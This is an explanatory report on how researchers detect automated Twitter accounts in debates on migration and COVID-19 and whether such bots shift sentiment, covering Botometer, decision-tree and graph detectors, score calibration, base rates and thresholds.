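# Automated accounts in Twitter debates on migration and COVID-19: how they are detected and whether they shift sentiment

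## What automated accounts are and why researchers look for them in public debates

An automated account, or bot, is a social media account on which software does some or all of the posting, sharing or following. Bots appeared early on Twitter, renamed X in 2023, because it let outside programmers read and post messages through an open interface. Many do routine, useful work, such as sending out disaster warnings. Others pass for ordinary people and take sides in political arguments. Researchers have looked for these accounts in many public debates, and some have studied whether they shift a debate's sentiment, which is the positive or negative tone of its messages as scored by software.

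"Shifting sentiment" can mean two things. One is a composition effect, in which the bots' own messages change the total. If a thousand bots post angry messages about migrants, the share of angry messages on the platform rises even if nobody reads them. The other is a response, in which people see the messages and then write or think differently. Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues (2024) make much the same distinction in *Human-machine social systems*. They note that hidden bots can change a collective outcome simply by behaving differently from people, even if no person changes anything, and that further changes come when people react. Counting tweets can establish a composition effect but not, by itself, a response.

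### Why migration and COVID-19

The UN refugee agency's report *Desperate Journeys* estimates that 2,275 people died in the Mediterranean in 2018, about six a day, and describes rescued people waiting on board for days to land. Italy's government had closed its ports to charity rescue ships. Sea arrivals in Italy fell from 119,369 in 2017 to 23,371 in 2018, according to The New Arab's *Annual migrant deaths in Mediterranean fall by over a quarter*.

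During Germany's debate over the UN migration pact, a Berlin start-up called Botswatch announced that bots had sent 28% of all tweets on the pact. Ralph Brinkhaus, who led the governing conservatives in parliament, warned of the "monstrous power" of such campaigns, as DW's *Germany mulls social media bot crackdown* (2018) reports, and politicians from several parties called for labels on bots. A statement for a United Nations migration conference repeated the 28% figure as fact. But nobody outside the company could check it, because Botswatch cited data privacy and would not give details of the accounts, according to the computer scientist Florian Gallwitz and the data journalist Michael Kreil, whose *The Social Bot Fairy Tale* denies that there is any evidence for social bots at all.

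In May 2020 the American broadcaster NPR reported that nearly half of the accounts tweeting about the coronavirus were likely bots (Michigan Public, *Researchers*, 2020). The figure came from a Carnegie Mellon University team that had examined more than 200 million tweets. Roberts (2020), in *Who's a Bot?*, noted that Hillary Clinton shared the headline with her 27.9 million followers. False stories about the virus had also done harm offline. In England people had set fire to dozens of phone masts, attacks that officials blamed on a theory linking the virus to 5G.

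The headline referred to accounts, but the story beneath it gave a figure of about 45% of tweets. These are different quantities because one account can send thousands of tweets. Carnegie Mellon University's own announcement, *Many Twitter Accounts Spreading COVID-19 Falsehoods May Be Bots*, raises another doubt. It says that 34% of tweets about "reopening America" came from definite bots and 66% from accounts that were "possibly humans with bot assistants". Those figures add up to 100%, which would mean that none of the tweets came from people tweeting unaided.

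By then, the search for bots was an established field. Researchers had already reported them in the 2016 American election and the Brexit referendum. In *Social Bots*, Yang, Varol and colleagues (2024) count 911 publications on the subject, with elections the most common topic.

### What researchers collect

A tweet is a post of up to 280 characters, originally 140. A hashtag is a word preceded by # that links a post to others on the same topic. An account's followers are the people who have signed up to receive its posts, and a retweet passes somebody else's post on to one's own followers. A bot that only retweets writes nothing itself, so the tone of what it spreads comes from the original posts.

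In *The role of bot squads in the political propaganda on Twitter*, Caldarelli, De Nicola and colleagues (2019) studied the Italian migration debate by collecting tweets in real time that contained any of ten Italian keywords, including *migranti* (migrants), *clandestini* (illegal immigrants), *scafisti* (smugglers who pilot the boats), *naufragio* (shipwreck) and *sbarco* (disembarkation). Between 23 January and 22 February 2019, they gathered 1,082,029 tweets from 127,275 accounts. Their detector, a program that uses an account's public data to classify whether it looks like a bot, flagged 9,396 accounts, a little over 7%, though some of these may not be bots.

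The choice of keywords determines which tweets count as part of the debate. A tweet demanding closed ports was never collected if it used none of the keywords, while a tweet about a shipwreck in the Caribbean could have been. Data collected this way also doesn't show which tweets people saw. Gorwa and Guilbeault (2018) report in *Unpacking the Social Media Bot* that Twitter raised this objection to outside research on bots, but they were not much impressed by it because only Twitter held the missing data. The company ended free access to its data in 2023, so the evidence comes mostly from older tweets.

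### Bots, trolls and the accounts in between

Gorwa and Guilbeault wrote their typology because people were using the word "bot" for six different things. Crawlers are programs that download and index web pages. Chatbots hold a conversation with a user, as Siri does. Spambots were originally hijacked computers that send junk mail, but the word now also covers accounts that push advertisements. Social bots are automated accounts on social networks. Sockpuppets are false identities run by people, and are often called trolls when a government or political group runs them. Cyborgs are accounts run partly by software and partly by a person.

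Articles on political manipulation often begin with reports that bots produce more than half of all web traffic, which confuses different kinds of bots. Gorwa and Guilbeault point out that the bots in these reports are mostly crawlers, which don't communicate with people. Seven years later, *What is a Social Media Bot?* (Ng and Carley, 2025) includes a similar figure in its conclusion.

In the strict sense, a social bot is an automated account that passes for a person, but the term is often used more loosely. Caldarelli and colleagues apply it to any account that software governs "completely or in part", whether or not the account poses as a person. Pew Research Center (2018) also defined Twitter bots broadly, as accounts that can post or interact in an automated way. Twitter's *Bot or not* defines a bot as "an automated account — nothing more or less". Ng and Carley collected 18 definitions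 from academic papers and objected that many of them include malice in the meaning of the word. Their own definition covers any automated account that creates, spreads or collects content, or that makes and breaks connections, whether its purpose is good or bad. This definition is tidier, but it groups @CoronaUpdateBot, which posted public health information, with automated accounts that pose as patriots and spread rumours.

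Unlike bots, troll accounts are operated by people. The Internet Research Agency, a company near St Petersburg, allegedly employed hundreds of writers, but journalists called its accounts Russian bots and Russian trolls interchangeably. Researchers have also confused the terms, and Gorwa and Guilbeault mention an experiment in which the experimenter operated the "bots" by hand. The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence's *Robotrolling* (2020) distinguishes automated accounts from coordinated anonymous humans.

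Coordination is different from automation, because people can agree to post the same slogan at the same hour without any software. The German debate on the pact may have been coordinated in this way. In Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Too little too late*, Jakob Guhl describes a collection of 267,865 German tweets on the pact, part of research that found right-wing extremists played an outsized role in the online discussion. If organised people drove that debate, a law requiring bots to be labelled would not have affected them.

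### Four hard cases

When an account is hard to classify, Gorwa and Guilbeault suggest asking how it works, what it can do and what its owner uses it for. These questions help but do not always give a clear answer.

An account that uses software to post a newspaper's headlines as they appear is automated, but it is not a social bot in the strict sense because it does not pretend to be anyone. The April 2026 version of X's *Automation rules* allows automatic posts from outside sources such as news feeds, and X's *About automated account labels* describes a label that links such an account to the person who runs it. Researchers may well still count it as a bot. Caldarelli and colleagues found relatively more bots around a community of newspapers, charities and left-wing politicians, and suspected that automated accounts spreading news were the reason.

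A doctor who writes her own tweets but schedules them to post later is harder to classify. Gorwa and Guilbeault raise the same problem about users of Tweetdeck, a popular scheduling program, and leave it open because there is no agreed level of automation at which a person becomes a cyborg. A definition that includes partly automated posting would cover her account. That would be a bad result for a study of sentiment, because the opinions and tone are hers and the software only changes when the tweets appear.

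Some very active Twitter accounts are run by people. A retired man who retweets 300 times a day over fifteen waking hours does so once every three minutes, which is tiring but possible. Yoel Roth, then head of site integrity at Twitter, said that when he investigated very active accounts, he often found people who were homebound, worked in social media, or cared a great deal about something. He also received a daily sample of tweets in which one user dismissed another with some version of "Whatever, bot". After weeks of checking the accused accounts by hand, he had found no bots among them. This is better evidence that users guess badly than that bots are rare, because Roth worked for a company with an interest in a low count, and people direct that insult at opponents rather than at advertising accounts.

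In the reverse of the doctor's arrangement, a language model writes an account's posts and a person approves and sends them. The account is automated because software at least partly produces the posts, and if its profile shows an invented nurse, it is also a social bot. X requires prior written approval for AI bots that reply automatically, but someone who reads and sends each draft probably falls outside that rule. Such accounts are also hard to detect. Ng and Carley had three language models write 20 coronavirus tweets each and ran the tweets through their detector, BotHunter, which gives a score between 0 and 1. The average score was 0.69, just below the 0.70 at which they call an account a bot.

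The makers of Botometer, the detector most used in social science, reported in Nieman Lab's *How many bots are on Twitter?* (2022) that they had observed "a broad spectrum of behaviors mixing the characteristics of bots and people". A study that compares bots with people has to draw a line somewhere on that spectrum, and it may classify the doctor and the newspaper as either.

### How flagged accounts differ from the rest

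Ng and Carley made the largest comparison of the two groups, using about 5 billion tweets from some 200 million users. The tweets were posted between 2018 and 2021 around seven events: elections in Asia, Canada and the United States, two superhero films, the coronavirus and the campaign to reopen America. BotHunter flagged 21.9% of users as bots on average, and up to 43% in the American election data. Carley also led the work behind the "nearly half" headline.

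The flagged accounts tweeted more often, retweeted more, and used more hashtags, mentions, abusive words and swearing. The other accounts replied and quoted more, wrote "I" more, and posted more pictures. Some of these findings are close to circular, because Carley's team has described using tweeting frequency and patterns of mentions to decide which accounts are bots.

The paper contradicts itself on tone, which matters most here. Its abstract reports that bots use more positive terms, but its results section reports that humans express more positive sentiment. In the American and Canadian election data, the flagged accounts used more sentiment words. Ng and Carley read this as "a deliberate attempt" to polarise, but word counts cannot show intent. In a better check, which removed retweets from the film data because they repeat other people's words, most of the differences remained.

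They also looked at who the accounts interacted with. On average, 90% of a flagged account's contacts were human, compared with 93% for a human account. A contact could be any retweet, mention, quote or reply, so a high share of human contacts doesn't necessarily mean that bots were influencing people. For example, a bot that constantly retweets a singer has a human contact who may never notice it.

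### The argument in five premises

The worry that bots distort a debate is usually put as a single claim. It needs several things to be true:

1. Many of the accounts in the debate are automated.
2. Their messages differ in tone from the messages people write.
3. There are enough of those messages to move the total.
4. People see them.
5. People who see them write or think differently as a result.

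The first three are enough for a composition effect. A response from people depends on the last two, and it could happen even if the third is false, because a few widely read bots might persuade people without visibly changing any average.

Each premise can fail independently of the others. The first fails if most of the accounts the detector flags belong to real people, such as retirees who have time to tweet often. *A model for the Twitter sentiment curve* (Aletti, Crimaldi and Saracco, 2020) provides evidence on the second and third. It scored the tone of Italian tweets about migration. Among tweets with a clear positive or negative tone, 49.6% were positive overall, only slightly more than the 48.0% from flagged accounts. Flagged accounts also sent only 4,124 of the 367,367 tweets, about 1%, so even a large gap would have barely changed the overall percentage. In Italian tweets about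 COVID-19, flagged accounts were more positive, at 54.0% compared with 50.6% overall.

A large number of bots does not guarantee them a large audience. *Bots' Activity on COVID-19 Pro and Anti-Vaccination Networks* reports that, in a network of Spanish-language accounts opposed to COVID-19 vaccines, bots made up 9.0% of accounts and posted 9.4% of messages, but received 7.6% of impressions (a measure of audience) and 4.8% of interactions. The shortfall in audience per message was well within what chance could produce, but the shortfall in interactions was not, as people engaged with a bot's message about half as often as with a human's.

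The fifth premise can fail because a person can read a bot's tweet without being affected by it. Twitter measured a tweet's influence by its impressions, and Roth, whose team did the measuring, conceded that this left the harder question open: "people saw it, but did it matter?"

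## How a detector turns an account into a score

The argument's first premise is that many accounts in a debate are automated. Twitter did not tell researchers which accounts those were, so they used detectors. To build most detectors, developers collect accounts already known to be bots or people and describe each one in numbers. An algorithm then finds the combinations of numbers that best separate the two groups. The result is a classifier, a program that can sort any new account into one of the two groups. Its output depends at least as much on the labelled accounts as on the algorithm.

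### A decision tree trained on bought followers

Caldarelli and colleagues used one of the simplest detectors available for the Italian migration data. They rebuilt a classifier from *Fame for sale* by Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues (2015), which studied a different problem, fake followers. These are accounts that companies create in bulk and sell to customers who want to look popular.

In April 2013 Cresci's team ordered 3,000 fake followers from three websites, at $13 to $19 per thousand. Two of the sellers delivered more than the team ordered, and 155 accounts from the third were suspended almost immediately, which left 3,351. To find real people, the team opened an account called @TheFakeProject and invited humans to follow it. It sent a CAPTCHA to each of the account's 574 followers, and 469 solved it. Another 1,481 human accounts came from Italians who had tweeted about the 2013 election,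 and two sociologists spent about two months checking them by hand. The team then randomly selected 1,950 of the fake accounts to match the 1,950 human ones.

The researchers first tried existing rules of thumb. One popular scheme gave accounts points for 22 signs of a human user, such as a profile picture, a biography and the use of punctuation. It identified only 185 of the 3,351 bought accounts as bots. Some individual signs worked much better than the full scheme. Checking only whether an account had at least 30 followers classified 88% of the accounts correctly. This suggested letting an algorithm choose the signs and the cut-offs.

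A feature is any number or yes-or-no fact that describes an account. Cresci's team sorted features by how long they took to collect, because Twitter limited how many requests a program could make per minute. One request returned 100 profiles, but the tweets or followers of only one account. At the limits they describe, fetching the profiles of the 127,275 accounts in the migration data would take under two hours, fetching their tweets at least a week, and fetching the lists of who follows whom about three months. The light version of the classifier therefore uses only the profile.

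The detector's most useful feature is the number of accounts a user follows divided by the square of the number of followers. Going by the team's totals, the average human in the training data followed 466 accounts and had 916 followers, while the average fake followed 451 and had 18. Those averages give ratios of about 0.0006 for the human and about 1.4 for the fake. The next most useful features are account age and the number of tweets. The remaining features include how quickly the account has followed others and whether the profile has a name, picture, address, biography and web link.

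A decision tree combines these features in a branching series of yes-or-no questions. To build it, the training algorithm tries out features and cut-offs and keeps the question that leaves the two resulting groups least mixed, then does the same within each group. One measure of mixing is entropy. If a fraction p of a group are fakes, its entropy in bits is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p),

which is 1 for an even mixture and 0 for a pure group. Information gain is the drop in entropy that comes from knowing a feature. Knowing the follower ratio removes 0.73 of the original 1 bit, and knowing the number of tweets removes 0.62. The finished tree had 15 questions and 16 end points, each marked human or fake.

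The tree classified 98.3% of accounts correctly in cross-validation, which trains on nine-tenths of the data, tests on the remaining tenth and repeats until every account has been tested. Caldarelli and colleagues reported a figure of more than 95%, and their rebuilt version performed equally well on the same data. Accuracy fell to about 90% when Cresci's team tested the tree on random Twitter users and on a sample of Barack Obama's followers, mixed with 1,401 leftover fakes. The team assumed that everyone in the two samples was human, so some of the apparent mistakes may have been correct classifications. But the fakes in this test came from the same three sellers as those in the training data, which made them easier to recognise.

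The bigger difficulty for a study of bots is that these fakes hardly behaved like bots. About 78% of them had sent practically none of their tweets through the programming interface that automated accounts use. Cresci and colleagues noted that fake followers are more passive than spammers and do not usually automate their posting. Caldarelli and colleagues were looking for accounts that help spread political messages, but their detector finds accounts whose profiles resemble those of followers on sale in 2013. A busy bot with thousands of followers could pass as human. A person who joined Twitter in January 2019, followed 300 politicians and journalists, and had 12 followers has a ratio of about 2, which is worse than the average fake's.

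### Botometer's thousand features

Botometer takes the opposite approach and measures nearly everything about an account. Indiana University released it in May 2014 as BotOrNot, and it had served more than a million requests by the time Davis, Varol and colleagues (2016) described it in *BotOrNot*. New versions followed in May 2016, May 2018 and September 2020. According to *An Analysis of Socialbots Activity and Influence in Modern Japanese Social Media* (2023), the training data grew from about 31,000 accounts in the first version to about 115,000 in the fourth.

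*Online Human-Bot Interactions* (Varol, Ferrara and colleagues, 2017) gives the fullest description of the early design. The detector downloads up to 200 of an account's recent tweets and up to 100 tweets that mention it, then computes 1,150 features of six types from them.

| Type | Examples |
|---|---|
| Profile | Account age, digits in the username, default picture, number of followers |
| Friends | Age, languages and popularity of the accounts it retweets or mentions, and of those that retweet or mention it |
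| Network | How densely the surrounding retweets, mentions and shared hashtags connect |
| Timing | Gaps between consecutive tweets, retweets and mentions |
| Content | Length of tweets, variety of words, proportion of verbs and adjectives |
| Sentiment | Happiness, emotional intensity, use of emoticons |

The total is so high because most measurements produce several features. For example, the gaps between an account's tweets yield eight: the smallest, largest, median and average gap, and four numbers for how spread out, lopsided, heavy-tailed and unpredictable the gaps are. A program that posts every ten minutes has an ordinary average gap, but its gaps barely vary.

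The sentiment features in the last row of the table are a problem for studies of tone. If a detector uses sentiment to decide which accounts are bots, a later finding that bots and humans differ in sentiment is partly a result of how the detector classified them. The effect may be small, since sentiment is one of six types of feature, but a study that compares the tone of the two groups should repeat the comparison with a detector that ignores what accounts write. The profile-based tree avoids this problem because it doesn't use sentiment.

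Botometer feeds the features to a random forest, a collection of decision trees. Each tree trains on a different random sample of the accounts and considers only a random selection of features at each split, so the trees make different mistakes. Varol and colleagues used 100 trees. If 62 of them classify an account as a bot, its raw bot score is 0.62.

The first training set had about 15,000 bots that other researchers had caught with honeypots (decoy accounts set up to attract bots) and about 16,000 verified humans. The forest reached an AUC of 0.95 on this data. AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen bot gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.85 on newer accounts that Varol's team had labelled by hand.

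Those hand-made labels were uncertain. Four volunteers helped the team sort 3,000 accounts into human, bot or undecided, working from examples and without precise instructions. They spent an average of 33 seconds on each human and 37 seconds on each bot. Pairs of annotators agreed on 75% of the accounts they both labelled, which is only moderate agreement after allowing for chance. The detector agreed with the annotators 79% of the time, slightly more often than they agreed with one another. The labels then went into the next round of training, so Botometer's scores depend partly on a few people's judgments, made in about half a minute per account.

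### Why a score is not a probability

A score of 0.62 means that 62% of the detector's decision trees classified the account as a bot. Many users misread it as a 62% chance that the account was a bot. Yang and colleagues, who include Botometer's makers, found this mistake so common that they changed the display to a scale from 0 to 5.

In version 3 they also began to calibrate the scores with a method called Platt scaling. It takes accounts whose labels are known and fits an S-shaped curve,

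calibrated score = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × raw score + b)),

choosing a and b so that, among accounts with a calibrated score of 0.8, about 80% are bots. Calibration moves the scores along the scale but keeps them in the same order, so it makes the detector no better at separating bots from people.

Even a calibrated score gives the probability that an account is a bot only if the population under study has the same proportion of bots as the training data. Botometer's training data contained roughly as many bots as people, which was almost certainly not true of Twitter as a whole. Where bots are rarer, an account with the same score is less likely to be one. Version 3 therefore added a second number, the "complete automation probability", which takes into account the base rate, the true fraction of bots among the accounts under study.

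The formula comes from Bayes' rule. Let S be an account's score. The probability that a random account is a bot and has score S is P(bot) × P(S | bot), where the second term is the share of bots that get this score. The probability that it is a human with score S is P(human) × P(S | human). The probability that an account with score S is a bot is the first of these divided by the sum of both. Yang and colleagues set P(bot) at 0.15, which gives

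P(bot | S) = 0.15 × P(S | bot) / [0.15 × P(S | bot) + 0.85 × P(S | human)].

They estimated P(S | bot) and P(S | human) by fitting smooth curves to the scores of the labelled accounts.

Suppose that 20% of bots and 5% of humans get scores in a narrow range. In a training set with 1,000 of each, 200 bots and 50 humans fall in that range, so 80% of the accounts there are bots. In a sample of 2,000 ordinary accounts, of which 15% are bots, the range contains 60 of the 300 bots and 85 of the 1,700 humans, so only 41% of the accounts there are bots. With a 15% base rate, a score has to be about 5.7 times as common among bots as among humans before an account with that score is more likely than not to be automated.

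The 15% is the top of a range estimated by Varol and colleagues. They ran an earlier version of the same detector on about 14 million English-language accounts and estimated that between 9% and 15% of active Twitter accounts were bots. That estimate depended on where they set the threshold, and it may not hold for a particular debate. If only 5% of the accounts discussing a shipwreck are bots, the probability in the example falls to 17%. The formula is sound, but using it requires knowing the share of bots, which is what most studies are trying to find out.

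### Version 4 and its specialised classifiers

A single forest has to find one pattern that fits every kind of bot, but Sayyadiharikandeh, Varol and colleagues showed in *Detection of Novel Social Bots by Ensembles of Specialized Classifiers* (2020) that no such pattern exists. In one well-known dataset, the best sign of old-fashioned spambots was how they used adjectives, since they mostly advertised products. For bots that promoted or attacked political candidates, it was the emotional intensity of their tweets, and for fake followers, it was the ratio of accounts followed to followers. Bots also differed more across datasets than people did. When the team trained a forest on one collection of accounts and tested it on another, humans still got low scores, but so did many of the bots.

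Version 4 therefore has seven forests. One is trained on all the accounts and is used mainly to recognise humans. Each of the other six is trained on one class of bot and an equal number of humans. The classes are simple bots, spammers, fake followers, bots that declare themselves, political bots and a remainder. To score an account, the program compares the highest score from the six specialised forests with 1 minus the general forest's score, which measures how human the account looks. If the specialised score is larger, the program assigns the account to that forest's class and gives it that score. Otherwise, it classes the account as human and gives it the general forest's low score. The program then calibrates the result as before.

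Suppose the general forest gives an account a bot score of 0.30, and so a human score of 0.70, and the highest specialised score is 0.65, from the forest for fake followers. Because 0.65 is below 0.70, the account counts as human and its score before calibration is 0.30. If the specialised score rises to 0.75, the account's score jumps to 0.75. The rule therefore pushes scores towards the two ends of the scale, and a small difference in behaviour can move an account most of the way across it. A person can also get a high score by resembling just one of six kinds of bot.

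On six datasets that the team mostly kept out of training, average recall (the share of bots that the detector finds) rose from 42% to 84%. Precision (the share of flagged accounts that are bots) rose from 52% to 64%. When the team pooled most of these datasets into a single test, recall rose only from 77% to 86%, and precision stayed at 70%.

The new version also exposed a weakness in the labels, which can become wrong when an account changes after it is labelled. Sayyadiharikandeh's team found 332 accounts that were listed as human in the training data and scored low in the old version but high in the new one. They inspected 50 of these and found that most of the labels were out of date. Some accounts had been inactive for years, and others had started spreading spam or had come under the control of outside applications.

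Version 4 needs an account's tweets as well as its profile, and Twitter's limits held it to 43,200 accounts a day. Yang and colleagues released BotometerLite, which uses only the profile and could handle about 8.6 million a day. Twitter attached a copy of the author's profile to every tweet it supplied, so researchers could run BotometerLite on tweets they had collected years earlier and score each account as it was at the time. Yang and colleagues chose the training data by trying every combination of eight datasets. The best combination used only five, because some datasets contradicted each other, and a random forest trained on one could do worse than guessing when tested on another. BotometerLite is faster than version 4 but somewhat less accurate, and it doesn't give separate scores for each class of bot. Its design is close to that of the classifier Caldarelli and colleagues used, but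 it is trained on several kinds of bot.

### Judging accounts by the company they keep

All the detectors described so far judge accounts one at a time, but some accounts look suspicious only when compared with others. Yang and colleagues describe the usual way to find them. The researcher chooses a measure of similarity, such as the number of messages two accounts have both retweeted, and groups the accounts that are most alike. The method needs no labelled examples, which is a great advantage when new kinds of bot keep appearing.

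Very active users and very popular tweets create overlap by chance, so a detector needs a threshold for how much similarity is too much. Caldarelli and colleagues solved the same problem to sort Italian politicians and newspapers into political camps by the users they had in common. Their model gives each possible link a probability that depends only on how active or popular its two ends are. If accounts A and B link to a given item with probabilities p and q, both do so by chance with probability p × q, and the sum over all items is the expected overlap. Two accounts that each retweet a random 1% of 10,000 messages will have about one in common. If they have forty in common, chance is a poor explanation. But the forty could come from one program running both accounts, two volunteers working through a party's list, or two strangers who admire the same minister.

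Graph-based detectors also use connections, but they learn from labelled accounts. Each account starts as a list of numbers that describes its profile and tweets. The program then adds a weighted average of the lists of the account's neighbours, which are the accounts that follow it or that it follows. After two rounds, the list also reflects the neighbours' neighbours, and a final step turns it into a classification. Training adjusts the weights. An account with an unremarkable profile can therefore get a high score because it is connected to hundreds of bots. The main test sets are TwiBot-20, with 229,573 users and about 33 million tweets, and TwiBot-22, with nearly a million labelled accounts. Katyal (2026) notes in *Account-history features for social bot detection* that the graph detector BotBR had the best reported results on TwiBot-22 in 2025. Graph detectors are hard to use on a debate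 with a hundred thousand participants because they need lists of who follows whom, which are the slowest data to collect.

The newest detectors use a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-2 to turn the text of a profile into numbers. A second network processes all the numerical data, including measures of the account's habits. To measure those habits, *TRACE-Bot* writes the account's history as a string of letters, with O for an original tweet, R for a retweet and P for a reply, and compresses it like a computer file. A long run of Rs shrinks far more than a person's irregular mixture of letters. *TRACE-Bot* also runs two programs that estimate whether a machine wrote each tweet.

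Wang's team compared TRACE-Bot with 11 earlier detectors on two datasets that contain both humans and bots that use language models. Fox8-23 has 1,140 bots found on Twitter and 1,140 humans. BotSim-24 has 1,906 bots from a simulation and 1,000 humans. The table lists some of the detectors and the percentage of test accounts each classified correctly. The last three rows show the results for TRACE-Bot when it used only one kind of data.

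| Detector | Method | Fox8-23 | BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BotRuler | Hand-written rules | 54.2 | 50.0 |
| BotMoE | Profile, text and graph | 93.2 | 66.3 |
| CACL | Graph | 98.0 | 97.0 |
| LMBot | Language model with graph data | 89.7 | 48.5 |
| TRACE-Bot | Language model, profile and behaviour | 98.5 | 97.5 |
| TRACE-Bot | Profile only | 98.5 | 99.0 |
| TRACE-Bot | Behaviour only | 88.2 | 55.0 |
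| TRACE-Bot | Tweets only | 82.2 | 79.5 |

BotRuler flagged almost every account in BotSim-24 as a bot and was right half the time, so a score of 50% on that benchmark is no better than guessing. By this standard, LMBot and several of the graph detectors had learned little that applied to simulated accounts. BotRuler's result also means that the test set held equal numbers of bots and humans, although Wang and colleagues write that they kept the original ratio of almost two to one. CACL scored within half a percentage point of TRACE-Bot on both sets, so it is hard to say which approach is better.

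In Wang and colleagues' tests, profile information alone did as well as the complete system on Fox8-23 and better on BotSim-24. These results suggest that profile information accounts for nearly all of the detector's performance, although Wang and colleagues conclude that combining all three kinds of data makes it reliable.

### Accounts that use language models

Xiong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity*, contrast older bots, which followed scripts, with accounts that use a language model to write a new reply for each situation and adjust it to the recipient. Repetition, a small vocabulary and clumsy grammar had been useful signs of automation, but Katyal, drawing on earlier work by the computer scientist Emilio Ferrara, points out that they came from crude templates rather than from automation itself. When a good language model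 writes the text, features such as Botometer's variety of words and balance of adjectives become much less useful.

An account's history is harder to fake than its text, because a language model can write a tweet but cannot change the date the account opened. Katyal tested how well history alone identifies bots. He took 2,432 Twitter accounts that other people had labelled by hand, 43% of them bots, and trained a random forest on 24 features such as account age, daily rate of tweeting, follower ratio and username structure. It reached an AUC of 0.977. A forest trained on 12 text features reached 0.830, and one trained on both sets reached 0.981, only slightly better than the account features alone.

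The comparison favors account history, however. The text features came from the biography and a single tweet per account, whereas Botometer would have used up to 200 tweets. The humans were also unusual, because 46% of them had Twitter's badge for verified public figures, compared with about 1% of the bots. A bot is easier to tell apart from a celebrity than from a pensioner with 40 followers, and the second task is the one that matters in a political debate. The data dates from 2017 and 2018, and since late 2022 anyone has been able to pay for the badge, so that feature has lost much of its value. Katyal acknowledges this, and also that he had no accounts run with a language model to test.

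The profile-only results on Fox8-23 suggest the same conclusion as Katyal's, and this time the bots did use language models. But the human half of that dataset comes from four datasets from 2019 or earlier, and the profile features include the date an account was opened. A classifier could score well by learning that the bots are newer, which would help little in telling a new bot from a new user. In BotSim-24, whose bots are simulated, it could score well by learning how the simulation fills in a profile. Account history probably does hold up better than text, but neither benchmark can show by how much.

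Better evidence would require more labelled accounts, and there are very few. Katyal writes that there is no public, hand-labelled collection of confirmed language-model bots. Fox8-23 comes closest with 1,140 bots, while the training data for Botometer's fourth version includes about 64,000 bots of all kinds. With so little to test on, published results vary widely. Xiong and colleagues cite work that reports more than 98% accuracy in controlled conditions and other work in which detectors missed up to 29.6% of language-model bots.

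This shortage hardly affects the migration tweets of 2019 or the first wave of COVID-19 tweets in 2020, which were posted well before ChatGPT appeared. Doubts about bot detection in those debates concern older problems, such as using bought followers as a proxy for bots and relying on labels that go out of date. A researcher repeating the Italian study on this year's posts would also face the shortage.

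## From scores to a count of bots in a large stream

A detector scores one account at a time, but the claim that bots distort a debate is about all of its accounts together. *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (Gallwitz and Kreil, 2022) describes how most researchers use these scores to estimate the share of bots in a debate. They collect tweets that contain certain keywords and run the accounts that posted them through a detector. They then choose a score above which an account counts as a bot, and report the share of accounts above that threshold. Many also report the share of tweets sent by these flagged accounts, which can be larger. In *Red Bots Do It Better* (2019), a study of partisan bots, flagged accounts were 21.1% of the total but sent 30.6% of the tweets.

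### Making the list and scoring it

How researchers choose the accounts to score has a large effect on the count. At a Botometer threshold of 50%, 67% of the accounts following German political parties counted as bots, compared with 3.8% of some 5.1 million accounts that had tweeted about vaccines. Gallwitz and Kreil attribute much of the difference to inactive accounts. A list of followers includes many people who have tweeted once or given up Twitter, and Botometer tends to give their accounts high scores. A keyword search finds only accounts that have posted on the topic.

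At Botometer's limit of 43,200 accounts a day, scoring the 127,275 accounts in the Italian migration data would take three days, and scoring the 5.1 million vaccine accounts would take about four months. BotometerLite would score the vaccine accounts in about 14 hours.

Some accounts disappear before anyone scores them. *Red Bots Do It Better* has no score for 35,029 accounts, 3.5% of its total. When Gallwitz and Kreil looked up 132 of the flagged vaccine accounts a few years later, 11 no longer existed. Twitter was trying to remove bots, so the missing accounts probably include a higher share of bots than those that remain. Suppose a debate has 100,000 accounts, of which 5,000 are bots. If Twitter suspends 2,000 of the bots and 1,000 people close their accounts before the scoring starts, even a perfect detector will count only 3,000 bots among the remaining 97,000 accounts, or 3.1% instead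 of 5%.

Late scoring can also raise the bot count, because Botometer can mistake people who have since stopped tweeting for bots. A detector that uses only profile data can avoid both problems by scoring the copy of the profile that came with each tweet.

### Choosing a threshold

Published thresholds for Botometer range from 0.25 to 0.76, according to *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), a French study of how people respond to fake news. A lower threshold catches more bots but also flags more people as bots (false positives). *Social bots sour activist sentiment without eroding engagement* (2024) uses 0.65, a compromise meant to limit false positives without understating the bots' impact. This reasoning is sensible, but it would justify 0.60 or 0.70 just as well.

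A threshold is also specific to one version of a detector. *Red Bots Do It Better* uses 0.3 instead of the usual 0.5, on the grounds that Botometer's third version had rescaled the scores and 0.3 was now as sensitive as 0.5 had been. Its figure of 21.1% is therefore not directly comparable with an older study's figure at 0.3.

*Brexit and bots* (2021), a study of a British election campaign, takes a more careful approach. Its main threshold flagged about 7% of users, and the researchers repeated the analysis with thresholds that flagged from the top 1% to the top 10%. The number of bots rose by a similar proportion at every threshold, so the rise doesn't depend on which one is used. The total does, because a threshold set to flag the top 7% of users would do so even if every user were human.

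Another option is to use two cut-offs. *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) treats accounts that score below 0.2 as human and those above 0.6 as bots, because bot-like people and human-like bots can both score in between. This suits a comparison of tone, since both groups should contain fewer misclassified accounts. It can't produce a total number of bots, because the accounts in between are left unclassified.

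The decision tree that Caldarelli and colleagues used on the Italian data has an implicit threshold, because each of its end points takes the label of most of the training accounts that landed there. Half of the training accounts were fakes. If the training data had contained one fake for every twenty people, some end points would have been labelled "human" instead, and the tree would have flagged fewer of the Italian accounts.

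### From flagged accounts to actual bots

The tree flagged 9,396 of the 127,275 accounts, or 7.4%. How many bots that implies depends on two error rates. Sensitivity is the share of bots that the detector flags, which is the same thing as recall. Specificity is the share of people that it correctly leaves alone. If the base rate is the true share of bots, then

flagged share = sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate).

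The first half of the sum counts the bots that the detector catches, and the second half counts the people it flags by mistake. Solving for the base rate gives

base rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

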